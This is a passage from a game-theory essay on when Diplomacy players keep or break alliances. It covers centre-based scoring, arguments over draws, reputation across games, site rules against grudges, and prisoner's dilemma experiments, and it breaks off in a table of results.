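In all these calculations, the survivors of a draw receive equal shares, but many tournaments base the shares on centre counts instead. *Tournament Scoring* (2020) calls the sum-of-squares rule perhaps the most popular of these systems. Under this rule, a player's share of a drawn game is the square of that player's centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts.

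Suppose two allies have 12 centres each, a third player has 10, and this is the last turn. Under sum-of-squares scoring, if nothing changes, each ally gets 144/(144 + 144 + 100), or 37.1 per cent of the points. If one takes two centres from the other, the position becomes 14–10–10. The stabber then gets 196/(196 + 100 + 100), or 49.5 per cent, and the victim falls to 25.3 per cent. The stabber gains about an eighth of the points for a solo win, despite still being four centres short of one.

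Other rules based on centres give similar results. The NADF rules for the 2025 world championship award 10 points per centre and a bonus for rank, and a sole leader gets 5 more points for each centre of their lead. *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System* gives each player, including those eliminated, a value of S² + 4S + 16, where S is the number of centres. Each survivor's score is their value as a percentage of the total.

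| Scoring rule | Points for a solo | Each ally at 12–12–10 | Stabber at 14–10–10 | Gain as a share of a solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Sum of squares | 100 | 37.1 | 49.5 | 12.4% |
| NADF | 451 | 175 | 226 | 11.3% |
| *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System* | 75 | 32.7 | 41.6 | 11.9% |

With equal shares, a player gains nothing by betraying an ally, even on the last turn. The threat of retaliation is gone by then, but it is only needed when a player could gain from betrayal.

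Equal shares endanger a different player, the smallest survivor. If four survivors hold 12, 11, 10 and 1 centres, each gets a quarter. Eliminating the smallest raises everyone else's share to a third, so the three large powers all have a reason to break any promise they made to the fourth. Under the sum-of-squares rule, their interests diverge. If the player with 12 takes the last centre, that player's share rises from 39.3 to 43.3 per cent, but the share of the player with 11 falls from 33.1 to 31.0 per cent. The player with 11 would therefore do better to protect the small power.

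The scoring rule can reverse the advice in the first example. Suppose the chances of a solo and a draw are the same as before, and a stab that ends in a draw leaves the centre counts unchanged. A player with 8 centres facing two opponents with 13 each gets only 0.16 from a peaceful draw under sum-of-squares scoring. A stab is worth 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.16, or 0.20, so stabbing is now the better choice. At 15–10–9, the leader gets 0.55 from a peaceful draw and a stab is worth 0.57, so the large gain from betrayal at 15 centres almost disappears. Rewarding centres thus encourages small grabs but gives a strong leader less reason to gamble on a solo.

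Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* notes that nearly all modern tournament systems count centres, and that most face-to-face games have to stop early for lack of time. The Milan final was therefore normal in combining a deadline with centre-based scoring. *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments* reports an extreme case, in which a player who was already certain to win colluded with another to pick up five or six more centres on the last move. It proposes not counting centres above 18, which would remove the reward for taking more while keeping the deadline.

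Researchers who build programs to play Diplomacy also use the sum-of-squares rule for drawn games, as in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) and *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). A program with this objective can gain by taking a partner's centres even when it has no chance of a solo win.

### The dispute over draws

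The less players value a draw, the more readily they should betray for a solo, and they have argued for decades about how much a draw is worth. If a share of a draw is worth D, a stab is worthwhile when the chance of a solo, s, is greater than (1 − d)D. With d at 30 per cent, that chance must exceed 35 per cent if D is a half, 23 per cent if D is a third, and zero if D is zero.

In the 1960s, Birsan belonged to the "Win Only" school, centred on New York, whose members considered every result except a solo equally bad. Their opponents thought sharing a draw was better than losing, and preferred draws with as few survivors as possible. They usually aimed for a three-way draw, because a two-way draw requires each partner to trust the other not to take an eighteenth centre. In 42 years of play, Birsan took part in only one two-way draw that rested on a real 17–17 stalemate.

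Calhamer defended the draw as a second-best aim. The rules treat 18 centres as enough to conquer the whole board, so when somebody wins, nobody else has really survived. Calhamer thought equal shares were justified because everyone in a draw has survived and might still have won if play had continued. A large power that objects to sharing with a small one can refuse the draw and try to eliminate the small power. Equal shares also give the smallest power a reason to keep fighting. Without that reason, it might collapse and let the leader win.

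Calhamer was more critical of players who valued a "strong second", meaning second place with perhaps 10 centres or more. A leader can offer them second place without giving up a solo, and the coalition then loses its strongest member. Calhamer also saw a danger in changing the value of a draw in either direction, because players will aim for a draw from the start if it is worth too much and have less reason to unite against a leader if it is worth too little. A worthless draw would weaken promises on both sides, because the leader would take any chance of a solo and the defenders would gain nothing by stopping it.

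*A Diplomacy Game Should Always Result In A Draw* takes the case for draws further, arguing that a game should end with three or four survivors if all seven players want to win, prefer a small draw to a large one and never miss a deadline. A polemic in the hobby magazine Diplomacy World attacks players who stay loyal for the sake of ratings that count a two-way draw as half a win. Dan Shoham, who won about half his games outright, urged players to treat a solo win as the only logical outcome, because they would otherwise avoid the risks needed to get one.

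The organiser Manus Hand devised a scoring system that gives slightly more points to the smaller powers in a draw. In Diplomacy World (2024), Eber Condrell recalls Hand's reasoning that a survivor with one centre had stopped a solo, while a player with 17 had failed to get one. Under this rule, taking an ally's centre on the last turn would slightly lower a player's score unless it produced a solo or eliminated somebody.

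James believes that modern players draw too often, partly because online ranking systems reward draws. Older statistics suggest that about half of games ended in a solo, compared with roughly 30 per cent in an informal survey of recent competitive games online. But players in the older games more often failed to send in orders, which left their centres easy to take, so the fall in solos may be due as much to players submitting orders more reliably as to a greater preference for draws.

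## The view that promises are worth keeping until very late

Players need allies for most of the game, whatever they think a draw is worth. Some theorists and players therefore conclude that even a selfish player should keep most promises until the end is close. In a game of known length, backward induction is an objection to this view.

### A small chance of an honest partner

Backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other is selfish. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) examines what happens if one player thinks there is a small chance that the other simply plays tit for tat.

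Two turns are enough to see the effect. Suppose France and Germany will deal with each other exactly twice, with Axelrod's payoffs. France thinks there is a probability p that Germany is honest, meaning that it plays tit for tat. Otherwise, France expects Germany to be selfish and defect on both turns. A selfish Germany has no reason to do anything else, because France will defect on the last turn whatever happens. That leaves France with two sensible plans.

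| France's plan | Points if Germany plays tit for tat | Points if Germany always defects | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 7p |
| Defect twice | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 4p |

Cooperating first gives France one point less than the alternative if Germany is treacherous and two points more if Germany is honest. It is therefore at least as good on average when 1 + 7p ≥ 2 + 4p, where p is the probability that Germany is honest. This holds when p is at least one third.

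An honest partner becomes more valuable with more turns, because each extra turn of cooperation brings 3 points instead of 1. Trusting a traitor loses France one point however many turns there are, since France can stop cooperating after the first betrayal. Over N turns, cooperating until the last one beats constant defection when p is at least 1/(2N − 1). This threshold is one in five for three turns and one in 27, or about 4 per cent, for the fourteen turns up to Fall 1907.

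France has another alternative besides constant defection. Under tit for tat, an honest Germany forgives, so in a game of three or more turns France can defect first and then cooperate once to make peace. If Germany is honest, France gets 5 + 0 over those two turns instead of 3 + 3, which is one point less. If Germany is treacherous, defecting first gets France one point more than cooperating from the start. Cooperating from the start is therefore the best plan only if p is at least one half, however long the game. If an honest Germany would never forgive a betrayal, France can't make peace and the lower threshold applies.

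So far, a selfish Germany has defected from the start, but it could instead pretend to be honest. In a three-turn game, suppose that keeping its promise on turn 1 is enough to make France trust it on turn 2. Germany can then betray France on turn 2 and score 3, 5 and 1 over the three turns, for a total of 9. If it betrays France on turn 1, it scores 5, 1 and 1, for a total of 7.

Kreps and colleagues prove that this works in general. Tit for tat never defects first, so a player who defects first reveals that they are selfish. Backward induction then applies, and both players defect for the rest of the game. With many turns left, a selfish player has too much to lose by revealing this, so they copy tit for tat exactly. The other player also gains little by defecting. So the number of turns on which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the chance of tit for tat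 but not on the length of the game. In any equilibrium that the players could not jointly improve on, all the defections come near the end.

The limit is too generous to be much use in a short game. With Axelrod's payoffs and a 10 per cent chance that the partner plays tit for tat, the formula guarantees that a selfish player will keep imitating tit for tat only while more than 62 turns remain. For a fourteen-turn game, it guarantees nothing unless the chance is above one half. Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose. In one example where the partner is certain to play tit for tat, the formula allows defection in the last ten turns, although a rational player would defect only on the last.

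The doubt can also be less direct. France may know that Germany is selfish, but if Germany isn't sure that France knows, Germany may still behave honestly in the hope of fooling France. France then pretends to be fooled, because it benefits too. Two experienced players could keep an alliance going this way even if they expect each other to turn eventually.

All this requires players to at least suspect that some others are honest. Some Diplomacy players do put an alliance before a win. Rosen once planned an endgame assuming that either of two allies would stab the other to win, but they eliminated Rosen and shared a draw. It is less clear that such players would last among selfish ones. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) used computer simulations of the fixed-length game and found that partial cooperation can flourish for long periods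 before others exploit it and it dies out. *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* (Guttman) added rational players to an evolutionary model and derived the uncertainty that Kreps and colleagues had assumed.

### Betraying one ally in front of the others

In a two-player model, only the victim can react to a betrayal. In Diplomacy, everyone sees the orders, so the five other players can also stop cooperating with the traitor. Suppose that k players do so, including the victim. With Axelrod's payoffs, a stab against one of them still gains the traitor 2 points, but now loses 2k points on each later turn. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the continuation probability w is at least 1/(k + 1), which is one half if only the victim reacts, one quarter if three players do and one seventh if all six do. A promise can therefore be worth keeping even when the game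 is likely to end soon, if enough players would react to a betrayal.

In the essay *True Blue*, Ohlman, a player who claims no high ranking, describes how a reputation for honesty might help a player. An undecided player has to choose between a partner who always means what they say and an expert liar. The choice comes up when the two propose different opening plans, when their information conflicts in mid-game, and near the end, when a decisive joint attack would leave the undecided player exposed to whichever partner they chose. Ohlman expects the honest partner to be the obvious choice each time. Ohlman's rule only forbids players to do what they have expressly said they would not do. It doesn't require permanent alliances or trust in others.

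However, stabbing k allies at once multiplies both the gain and the loss by k, so the threshold returns to one half. *Austria's End of Game Statement from Game "Chopin"*, in the online Diplomacy magazine The Diplomatic Pouch, describes how Dan Shoham did something similar as Austria in an eleven-power game on a more crowded map. Shoham had offered to leave Russia alone if it would fight England. Russia was suspicious, so Shoham pointed to his perfect record of loyalty to Italy and Turkey.

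The offer was sincere, but it made Russia's trust depend on how Shoham treated Italy and Turkey. When Shoham decided to stab them in Fall 1906, Russia was sure to see Austria as dangerous. Shoham would have preferred to leave Russia in peace, but attacked all three on the same turn. Austria took two of Italy's four centres and one of Russia's four, and trapped Turkey's armies on their peninsula.

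Everyone except France then punished the betrayal by turning against Austria. A year later Austria had 12 centres and faced 20 enemy units. Shoham won in 1911, but only by guessing right eight times in a row at even odds, a chance of 1 in 256.

Shoham had also found it hard to learn anything from Italy's perfect loyalty, because an ally with plans like Shoham's own would have behaved just as well until the time came to strike. Similarly, in the model of Kreps and colleagues, as long as a selfish player has reason to copy tit for tat, good behaviour doesn't make honesty any more likely than it seemed at the start.

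### Vendettas and threats to throw the game

A victim can do more than refuse to cooperate, and can spend the rest of the game hurting the traitor. In the earlier example, a player with 15 centres had a stab worth 0.50 and loyalty worth 0.33. If a vengeful victim handed centres to a rival, removing any chance of a draw and cutting the chance of a solo from 40 to 25 per cent, the stab would be worth only 0.25. The threat therefore deters the stab only if the player thinks the victim is at least two thirds likely to carry it out.

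Persuading someone of that is difficult because, as Rosen points out, every player has an incentive to seem like the sort who would rather be eliminated than see a traitor win. Other players therefore tend to ignore such claims, even true ones. The players' own standards can make a threat even less believable. In The Diplomatic Pouch's *Russia's End of Game Statement from Game Cut-Throat*, Shoham recalls a debate about legitimate aims in which many players held that nobody should act on vengeance or even threaten it.

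Some players do carry out the threat. *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* describes an Italian player who threw the game on the larger map to Germany, Turkey's main rival, after Turkey seized half of Italy's empire. Italy invited German armies across its undefended border and used its remaining units to support German attacks on Turkey. Austria, another of Turkey's victims, joined in. Turkey fell from near the top to a distant third, and Italy also finished badly. The revenge came too late to protect Italy in that game, but the author hoped it would discourage betrayal in later ones.

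A victim's power to throw the game to another player depends on how close that player is to winning. Someone with three centres can give away the win only to a player within three centres of the target. Calhamer would have liked a target lower than 18 centres, such as 16 or 12, but worried that it would be especially vulnerable to such threats. The threat should therefore work best late in the game, when the traitor has a strong rival, and it does little against a leader whose nearest competitor is far behind.

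Grudges can also help a traitor. In the Chopin game, a power called Lowland had driven France out of its home centres and refused to join any alliance that included it. Shoham encouraged France to take revenge on Lowland, and France kept helping Austria even after this no longer served its own interests. A collection of advice from frequent winners in The Diplomatic Pouch recommends considering the risk of a vendetta before any stab, and waiting for a vendetta between two other players, because those two are unlikely to join the same coalition against a leader.

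Diplomacy World's *Selected Articles* advises a leader to look for a player in the opposing coalition who wants to settle an old score. *A Diplomacy Game Should Always Result In A Draw* blames many lost draws on players who won't forgive earlier stabs. Fear of a grudge may prevent a betrayal in 1903, but if the betrayal happens anyway, the grudge can make the victim a worse partner against a leader in 1908.

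### Players who want the alliance to last

Some players keep promises because they value the alliance itself. Others in the hobby call them "carebears", often as an insult. Diplomacy Across the Board's *How to Play Diplomacy Part 4 Deceptions* (2018) describes them as players who find the challenge in maintaining an alliance and care less about winning outright. It distinguishes them from "drawmongers", who keep alliances because they consider a draw a good result and a sign of skill.

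In *The Carebear Conundrum*, a discussion on webDiplomacy, one participant defends alliances that aim for a draw by saying that most people aren't top players and are wise to know their limits. In *The Mantra for Diplomacy Players*, Birsan gives a reason that applies to strong players too, which is that people play to enjoy themselves, make the game fun for others and earn their recognition. In Birsan's view, someone who has to force the capture of 18 centres has failed at diplomacy. Birsan would rather persuade the others to agree that one player has won or played a masterful game, and stop early.

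For players with these aims, refusing a profitable stab is rational because they value the alliance more than a solo. Their threats may also be easier to believe. If an ally betrays them, they have lost what they were playing for, so they have little more to lose by helping someone else win. Diplomacy Across the Board warns that a betrayed carebear may do that.

Still, a preference for cooperation supports a promise less well than tit for tat does. Kreps and colleagues consider a player who would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. If only one of the two players might be like this, the other will certainly defect on the last turn. The friendly player then defects in self-defence, and cooperation unravels back to the first turn. If each thinks the other might be friendly, they can cooperate until the last few turns, but only if each also expects the other to do so. Announcing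 a preference for draws may not create that expectation, because a player planning a stab would say the same.

A player's desire for a draw doesn't protect every ally either. In The Diplomatic Pouch's *German End of Game Statement*, England, France and Germany constantly reassured each other that nobody intended to stab. But the alliance was too slow to get past a stalemate line, and Austria held firm. Germany, which had wanted a shared draw throughout, then agreed to a three-way draw with Austria and England instead, and took Paris and Brest from France.

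### The same player with and without an oath

Two email games provide a rough test of how long a norm of keeping promises can delay betrayal. In *The Diplomacy Academy*, Shoham recalls that Rick Desper set up one game for selfish play and one for selfless play after a 1993 debate about the two styles. The players were anonymous, and both games used the normal rules for winning. Shoham played Russia in both, started with a similar alliance each time, and won both games.

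Players in the game Care-Bear were encouraged to follow an oath to keep all promises, seek no solo and join forces to destroy anyone who broke a promise (Desper, *Summary of Game "CareBear"*). Desper explains in *The GameMaster's End of Game Statement from Game Care-Bear* that the oath was meant as a law players could invoke to punish traitors. Players willing to face the consequences could still break it.

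In the selfish game, Cut-Throat, Shoham stabbed Turkey in 1903, Italy in 1904 and Germany in 1906, and won in 1907. In Care-Bear, Shoham allied with Turkey and Germany and stabbed neither until 1907. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Russia's End of Game Statement from Game Care-Bear* describes an earlier chance to stab. In Fall 1905, Turkey was too busy to study the board and let Shoham write the orders for all its units, which the rules of that game allowed. Shoham could have taken seven centres and reached 17. But Russia could build only four units that year, which would have given it 14 units against a united opposition with 17, so Shoham stayed loyal and waited.

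By 1907 Germany was suspicious. It suggested moves that fitted the alliance perfectly and would also have made a stab useless. Shoham didn't reply, so Germany couldn't defend itself properly without breaking the alliance first. Germany made a token defence and Turkey made none. Russia went from 11 centres to 17 that Fall and won with 20 the next year.

Shoham first stabbed a main ally four years later in Care-Bear than in the other game, but won only one year later. Two games won by the same player are not enough to measure the effect of an oath, and Shoham was planning the final stab as early as 1901. Fear of a united opposition held Shoham back in 1905, as this view predicts, but no longer did so once Shoham could expect to reach 18 centres before the others could organise. The oath may even have helped Shoham, because it made reasonable precautions look like disloyalty.

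The opposition had also shrunk. Six powers had centres at the end of 1905, but only four did after the stab in 1907, and France was down to one. The stab hit both Turkey and Germany, the only other powers of any size. Every elimination removes a player who could punish a betrayal, and when only two allies remain, nobody is left to take the victim's side.

Players sometimes keep a third survivor for this reason. In *Rationalist Diplomacy Game Two Post Game Discussion*, one player recalls discussing a two-way draw with Turkey but preferring a three-way draw. Turkey was better placed to stab for a solo win, and keeping Russia on the board would have given Turkey another opponent to get past.

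## Whether a betrayal follows a player into the next game

A player who betrays the last sizable rival has nobody left on the board to fear, but the victim may remember the betrayal the next time the two play. The assumption that nothing is at stake after the last turn is accurate in some Diplomacy settings and badly wrong in others.

Fear of a bad reputation can deter a small late grab much more easily than a stab that wins the game outright. Suppose a stab turns a three-way draw into a certain solo win, a gain of two thirds of a point. Seven players share one point per game, so an average player expects a seventh of a point. If distrust halved that, which is only a guess, the stabber would lose a fourteenth of a point in each later game. It would take more than nine games, all against people who knew about the stab, to cancel the gain. Taking two centres from an ally at 12–12–10 on the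 last turn gains only about an eighth of a point under sum-of-squares scoring, and two such games would cancel that.

### What later opponents can find out

On sites where players use named accounts, they can look each other up. According to a post in the webDiplomacy forum thread *Anonymous Games, Reliability, Etc*, anonymous games hide information such as an opponent's statistics, previous games and likely strategy. PlayDiplomacy's *Site Rules* describe two kinds of anonymous game, one that hides who is taking part and one that hides only which power each person plays. Players may claim to be anyone, since nobody can check until the game is over. The victim of a stab can then learn who did it, so even a stab in an anonymous game can affect a later one, but only if the two meet there under their own names.

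Even an open archive doesn't always show which attacks were stabs. Old orders show who attacked whom, but an attack is a stab only if it broke a promise, and players make most of their promises in private.

Many sites also publish a reliability rating, which measures how consistently players take part, not whether they keep their promises. A post in the forum thread *Reliability Ratings* gives vDiplomacy's formula. It averages the share of turns for which a player sent orders and the share of games the player did not abandon, cubes the result and multiplies it by 100. A player who missed 5 per cent of turns and abandoned 5 per cent of games would score 86, while one who betrayed every ally but never missed a turn or abandoned a game would score 100. On webDiplomacy, a low rating can keep a player out of some games, so missing deadlines has a definite penalty in later games, but betrayal doesn't.

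Players who know about a past stab may still not be free to act on it. Backstabbr's *Site Rules*, last updated in August 2026, treat lying and broken promises as fair play but forbid players to carry grudges from one game into another. PlayDiplomacy bans threats of reprisal for something that happened in a past game, as well as threats to retaliate in a future one. webDiplomacy's *Rulebook* forbids players to join a game with a former opponent if they have already decided to ally with or attack that opponent.

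These rules restrict rewards for loyalty as well as punishments for betrayal. PlayDiplomacy bans exchanging favours across games. According to the blog post *The Ethics of Diplomacy Part 3* (2020), a single alliance between acquaintances is acceptable if they agree to it during the game, but repeating it in many games is unfair.

No rule can stop a player from trusting a known traitor slightly less. Babcock, who has overseen 50 to 100 online games at a time, concedes this in *On Metagaming*. Babcock thinks that only anonymous games are completely isolated from each other, and that private use of outside knowledge is unavoidable in the rest. But a game master can forbid players from using that knowledge to recruit allies, because an alliance built on it looks unbreakable to everyone else. PlayDiplomacy similarly forbids players from passing on facts about an opponent from old games unless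 anyone on the site could find them.

Babcock reports that three of the first four games in one series had trouble of this kind, and that games 5 to 12 went very well under new house rules. But Babcock also began offering an anonymous game alongside each named one, so the players most likely to object may have moved to the anonymous games. Anonymous games are less popular, with only 50 to 65 starting for every 100 comparable named ones, perhaps because some players like having some history with each other.

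### The dispute over grudges

*Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* describes reputation as an investment for its author, who often plays against the same people. The author threw one game to Germany to punish Turkey, partly as an investment in reputation. Loyalty can also be such an investment. In the same game, a religious friend playing India swore before God not to attack. Italy left that border unguarded, both players sent their forces elsewhere, and the author planned to seek this friend out as an ally in future games.

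A commenter named JRM, who played a few dozen games in college, found this foreign. In JRM's group, being stabbed was part of the game, and carrying irritation into the next one seemed wrong, though JRM accepts revenge within the same game. Other commenters objected that players should try to win the game they are playing, and that once one person throws games to build a reputation, everyone else has to do the same.

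Grudges carried between games can also be unfair to other players. If Italy's player attacks Turkey's player in the next game regardless of the position, the target's neighbors gain an advantage they did not earn. Someone else may lose because of a quarrel they had no part in.

Another commenter replied to JRM with an example from the conquest game Risk. The commenter had promised a weaker neighbour a full turn's warning before any attack, so the neighbour could send every army against a rival who threatened them both. The neighbour couldn't have relied on that promise from a player known to lie whenever it helped them, even if the promise was sincere. JRM answered that players in the college group would "trust, but verify", and that a reputation for honesty would give nobody an advantage there. Both could be right about their own groups. A reputation for keeping promises helps only where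 people believe it applies inside the game, and they may not. The author had said that one acquaintance's well-known aversion to lying would be reason enough to trust them, but the acquaintance pointed out that anyone who plays Diplomacy without a prior agreement has waived the right to honesty.

### How a community can punish a stranger

If two players seldom meet, the victim alone can't deter much. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) examined whether other people could punish the betrayer, and found that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know only what has happened to them. Everyone cooperates until someone betrays them, then betrays everyone they meet. A single betrayal thus spreads through the group and eventually comes back to the person who started it. In a group of 14 who pair up at random each round, it could reach everyone in as few as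 four rounds.

But the threat has to be believable. Duffy and Ochs (2008) explain in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* that an early victim in a large group may prefer to absorb the loss, because passing it on would destroy cooperation that is still valuable. The norm also looks unattractive in Diplomacy, where it would require a stabbed player to betray innocent strangers in the next game.

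Kandori's other result is closer to what people usually mean by reputation. If every member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates it systematically, any mutually beneficial outcome becomes possible. But people must be able to tell from the label whom to punish, and a simple count of betrayals isn't enough for that. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) point out that you can't tell from a record of someone's actions alone whether they were an opportunist or were punishing one. People will hesitate to punish a traitor if doing so marks their own record the same way treachery would.

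Whether cooperation survives this depends on the payoffs. With Axelrod's numbers, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points, while defecting against a defector saves only 1. Clark and colleagues find that when the gain is at least as large as the saving, the only strict equilibrium is one where everyone always defects. An equilibrium is strict if anyone who changed their behaviour would do worse. The same result applies to Rosen's double-cross, where the gain and the saving are both 1 point.

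Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove that if a few people never cooperate, cooperation fails in large anonymous groups, and that making identities visible helps little. Letting partners talk during each meeting supports cooperation in much larger groups. Diplomacy players talk constantly, but the rules against sharing private knowledge of past games limit what they can say about past betrayals.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's betrayals

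Labels are useless if people can discard them. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model a large community in which strangers meet in pairs, can see each other's records and can take a new name for free. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, neither gets anything. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. Some members leave after every round, and newcomers replace them.

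When names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, and hardly anyone misbehaves. When players can change names freely, one can betray a partner for an extra point and return looking like an innocent newcomer. A new name has to be worth at least a point less than an established one to prevent this.

The community can create that difference by letting established members exploit newcomers some of the time, while the newcomers cooperate anyway. In each such meeting, the established member gets 2 points instead of 1 and the newcomer gets −1 instead of 1, so the pair loses a point overall. If members stay for ten rounds on average, the formula requires established members to exploit newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings. The average member then loses about half a point out of a possible ten. Honest newcomers are exploited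 too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

Under a harsher norm, everybody would stop cooperating after any betrayal. This would avoid the dues, but one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for good. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than one that requires dues. Traders of Magic cards had a version of this custom, in which the person without an established reputation mailed their card first. Similarly, a Diplomacy player with a new account might have to give support this turn in return for a promise of support on the next.

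Sites could also charge for a new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude honest players who are poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can get only once per community and that doesn't reveal their real name. Diplomacy sites approximate this by allowing one account per person. Backstabbr looks for duplicate accounts by analysing devices, browsers and networks, and a person reviews each possible match. The rule is mainly meant to stop one person from secretly playing two powers, but it also makes a bad reputation harder to escape.

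### Experiments with strangers and records

Duffy and Ochs tested Kandori's idea on 344 students playing a prisoner's dilemma for money. Each player earned 20 cents if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 30 cents and the other earned nothing. Each round had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. Some students kept the same partner throughout the game, and others got a random partner every round. The main sessions used groups of 14, in which cooperation was theoretically possible under either arrangement.

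Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, ran a similar experiment on 160 students in groups of four, with a 95 per cent chance of another round. They varied what students could see, and in one version let them give up 5 points to reduce their partner's score by 10.

| Experiment | Partners | What students could see or do | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
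| Duffy and Ochs | Fixed | Their own history together | 54.9% |
| Duffy and Ochs | Random, group of 14 | No records | 7.5% |
| Duffy and Ochs | Random, group of 14 | The partner's last choice | Under 20% |
| Camera and Casari | Random, group of 4 | No records | 59.5% |
| Camera and Casari | Random, group of 4 | Everyone's choices, without identities | 58.6% |
| Camera and Casari | Random, group of 4 | No records, but could pay to punish | 74.2% |
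| Camera and Casari | Random, group of 4 | Everyone's choices, with identities | 81.5% |

In the Duffy and Ochs experiment, students began at similar levels of cooperation whether they had fixed or random partners. Cooperation between fixed partners then rose from 46 per cent in the first half of the sessions to 63 per cent in the second, while between random partners it fell from about 10 per cent to under 5. When the experimenters switched groups that had learned to cooperate from fixed to random partners, cooperation collapsed. It recovered just as readily when they switched groups from random to fixed partners.

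Strangers in Camera and Casari's experiment cooperated far more, probably because the conditions favored it more. Betraying a cooperator gained 5 points instead of 10, students could expect 19 further rounds instead of 9, and in a group of four, each student had a one-in-three chance of being paired with any given member next. But Duffy and Ochs found no significant improvement in cooperation in groups of six, so group size alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

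Adding identities to the records raised cooperation by about 23 percentage points, though students mostly punished people who had cheated them personally and tended to disregard how a partner had treated others. In a later experiment, reported in *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games* (Camera and Casari, 2018), students could pay to see a partner's past conduct or to create a public record of it. They used both options, yet cooperated no more than students who had neither.

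These students couldn't negotiate, and each round took only moments, while a Diplomacy game can take weeks. Still, the results suggest that a named account deters betrayal mainly when the victim is likely to meet that account again.

### Where the shadow reaches past the last turn

That likelihood varies greatly between Diplomacy settings. The percentages below assume that organisers fill each board at random from the available players, and the club and site sizes are only examples.

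| Setting | Chance of meeting a particular opponent in the next game | What a new opponent can learn beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Seven friends who always play together | 100% | There are no new opponents |
| A club of 14 with two boards | 46% | Whatever members tell each other |
| A site with 1,000 active named accounts | 0.6% | Results and old orders |
| The same site, anonymous games only | 0.6% | Nothing |

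A betrayal is most likely to follow a player into the next game in a regular group of friends, where everyone remembers the promises as well as the moves. Site rules also interfere least there. PlayDiplomacy doesn't routinely investigate games between friends, and webDiplomacy sends people who know each other to private games where everyone knows about their connections.

Relationships outside the game can matter even more than the next game. *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* describes a game, moderated by its author, in which five colleagues allied against two outsiders and, apart from a few lapses, held together until both were eliminated. The colleague who organised the alliance said afterwards that showing the group could cooperate was far more important than winning a board game. The game ended there because it was late, so nobody found out whether the alliance would have survived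 with only its own members left to attack.

Tournaments lie in between. Players at a face-to-face event know each other's names, can talk between rounds and may meet again the next day, so a player who stabs someone in the first round can suffer for it later. After a stab in the final round, opponents can retaliate only at future events, and someone who travels to one tournament a year may not care. Online tournaments can remove even that risk by keeping players anonymous, and webDiplomacy forbids discussing identities in its anonymous tournaments.

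On a large site with named accounts, the prospect of future games does little to deter betrayal. Over twenty more games, a player on the example site would expect to meet a particular victim 0.12 times, so most of any punishment would have to come from strangers who bothered to read old games. In a series of anonymous games, there is almost no deterrent.

### Well-timed stabs and frequent lies

Even in a group with a long memory, it matters what people remember. In the discussion of *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory*, one player announced a policy of keeping agreements in about 70 per cent of games, and others immediately asked how anyone could check. Fifty games would usually be enough to distinguish 70 per cent from 50, since the expected difference of ten games is about three standard deviations, though one of them thought even 50 would be too few. Ten games would not be enough, because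 a player who is loyal half the time still has a 17 per cent chance of being loyal in seven or more.

A more serious objection was that the percentage doesn't show when the betrayals will come. Other players will expect someone who is loyal 70 per cent of the time to turn in the 30 per cent of cases where betrayal gains most. The player answered that a secret die roll before each game would decide whether to stay loyal. Both policies could produce the same number of betrayals, but an ally should treat them differently. With the die roll, a stab is equally likely whether the ally leaves one centre open or four, but if the player waits for the best opportunities, leaving one open is fairly safe and leaving four is not.

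A reputation for well-timed stabs may therefore do little harm in 1901, when a neighbour has few centres to lose and needs a partner who will send the promised support. It becomes a handicap as the player nears 18 centres, when allies who know the player's history start moving units home. A reputation for frequent lying does harm from the first turn, because nobody can plan a joint attack with a player whose promises are no guide to their orders.

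## When people betray: laboratory games and Diplomacy records

In Diplomacy, it is hard to tell how much the approaching end of the game alone contributes to betrayal, because a player often nears the 18 centres needed to win at about the same time. Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of the ending from the effect of being close to victory. In a prisoner's dilemma played for money, nobody wins outright, and anonymous partners who never meet again can't carry a grudge into the next game. If cooperation still falls as a known last round approaches, a shortage of time is enough to cause it.

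### Fixed and random endings of the same average length

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) reports an experiment in which 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles played short prisoner's dilemmas. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would continue. The chance of another round was either one half or three quarters, so games lasted two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, everyone knew that the game would last exactly two or four rounds. No two students met in more than one game.

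The table gives the percentage of students who cooperated in each round. It leaves out the first three games of each type, when the students were still learning.

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, one round | 10.3 | | | |
| Fixed, two rounds | 13.3 | 6.9 | | |
| Random, two rounds on average | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
| Fixed, four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
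| Random, four rounds on average | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |

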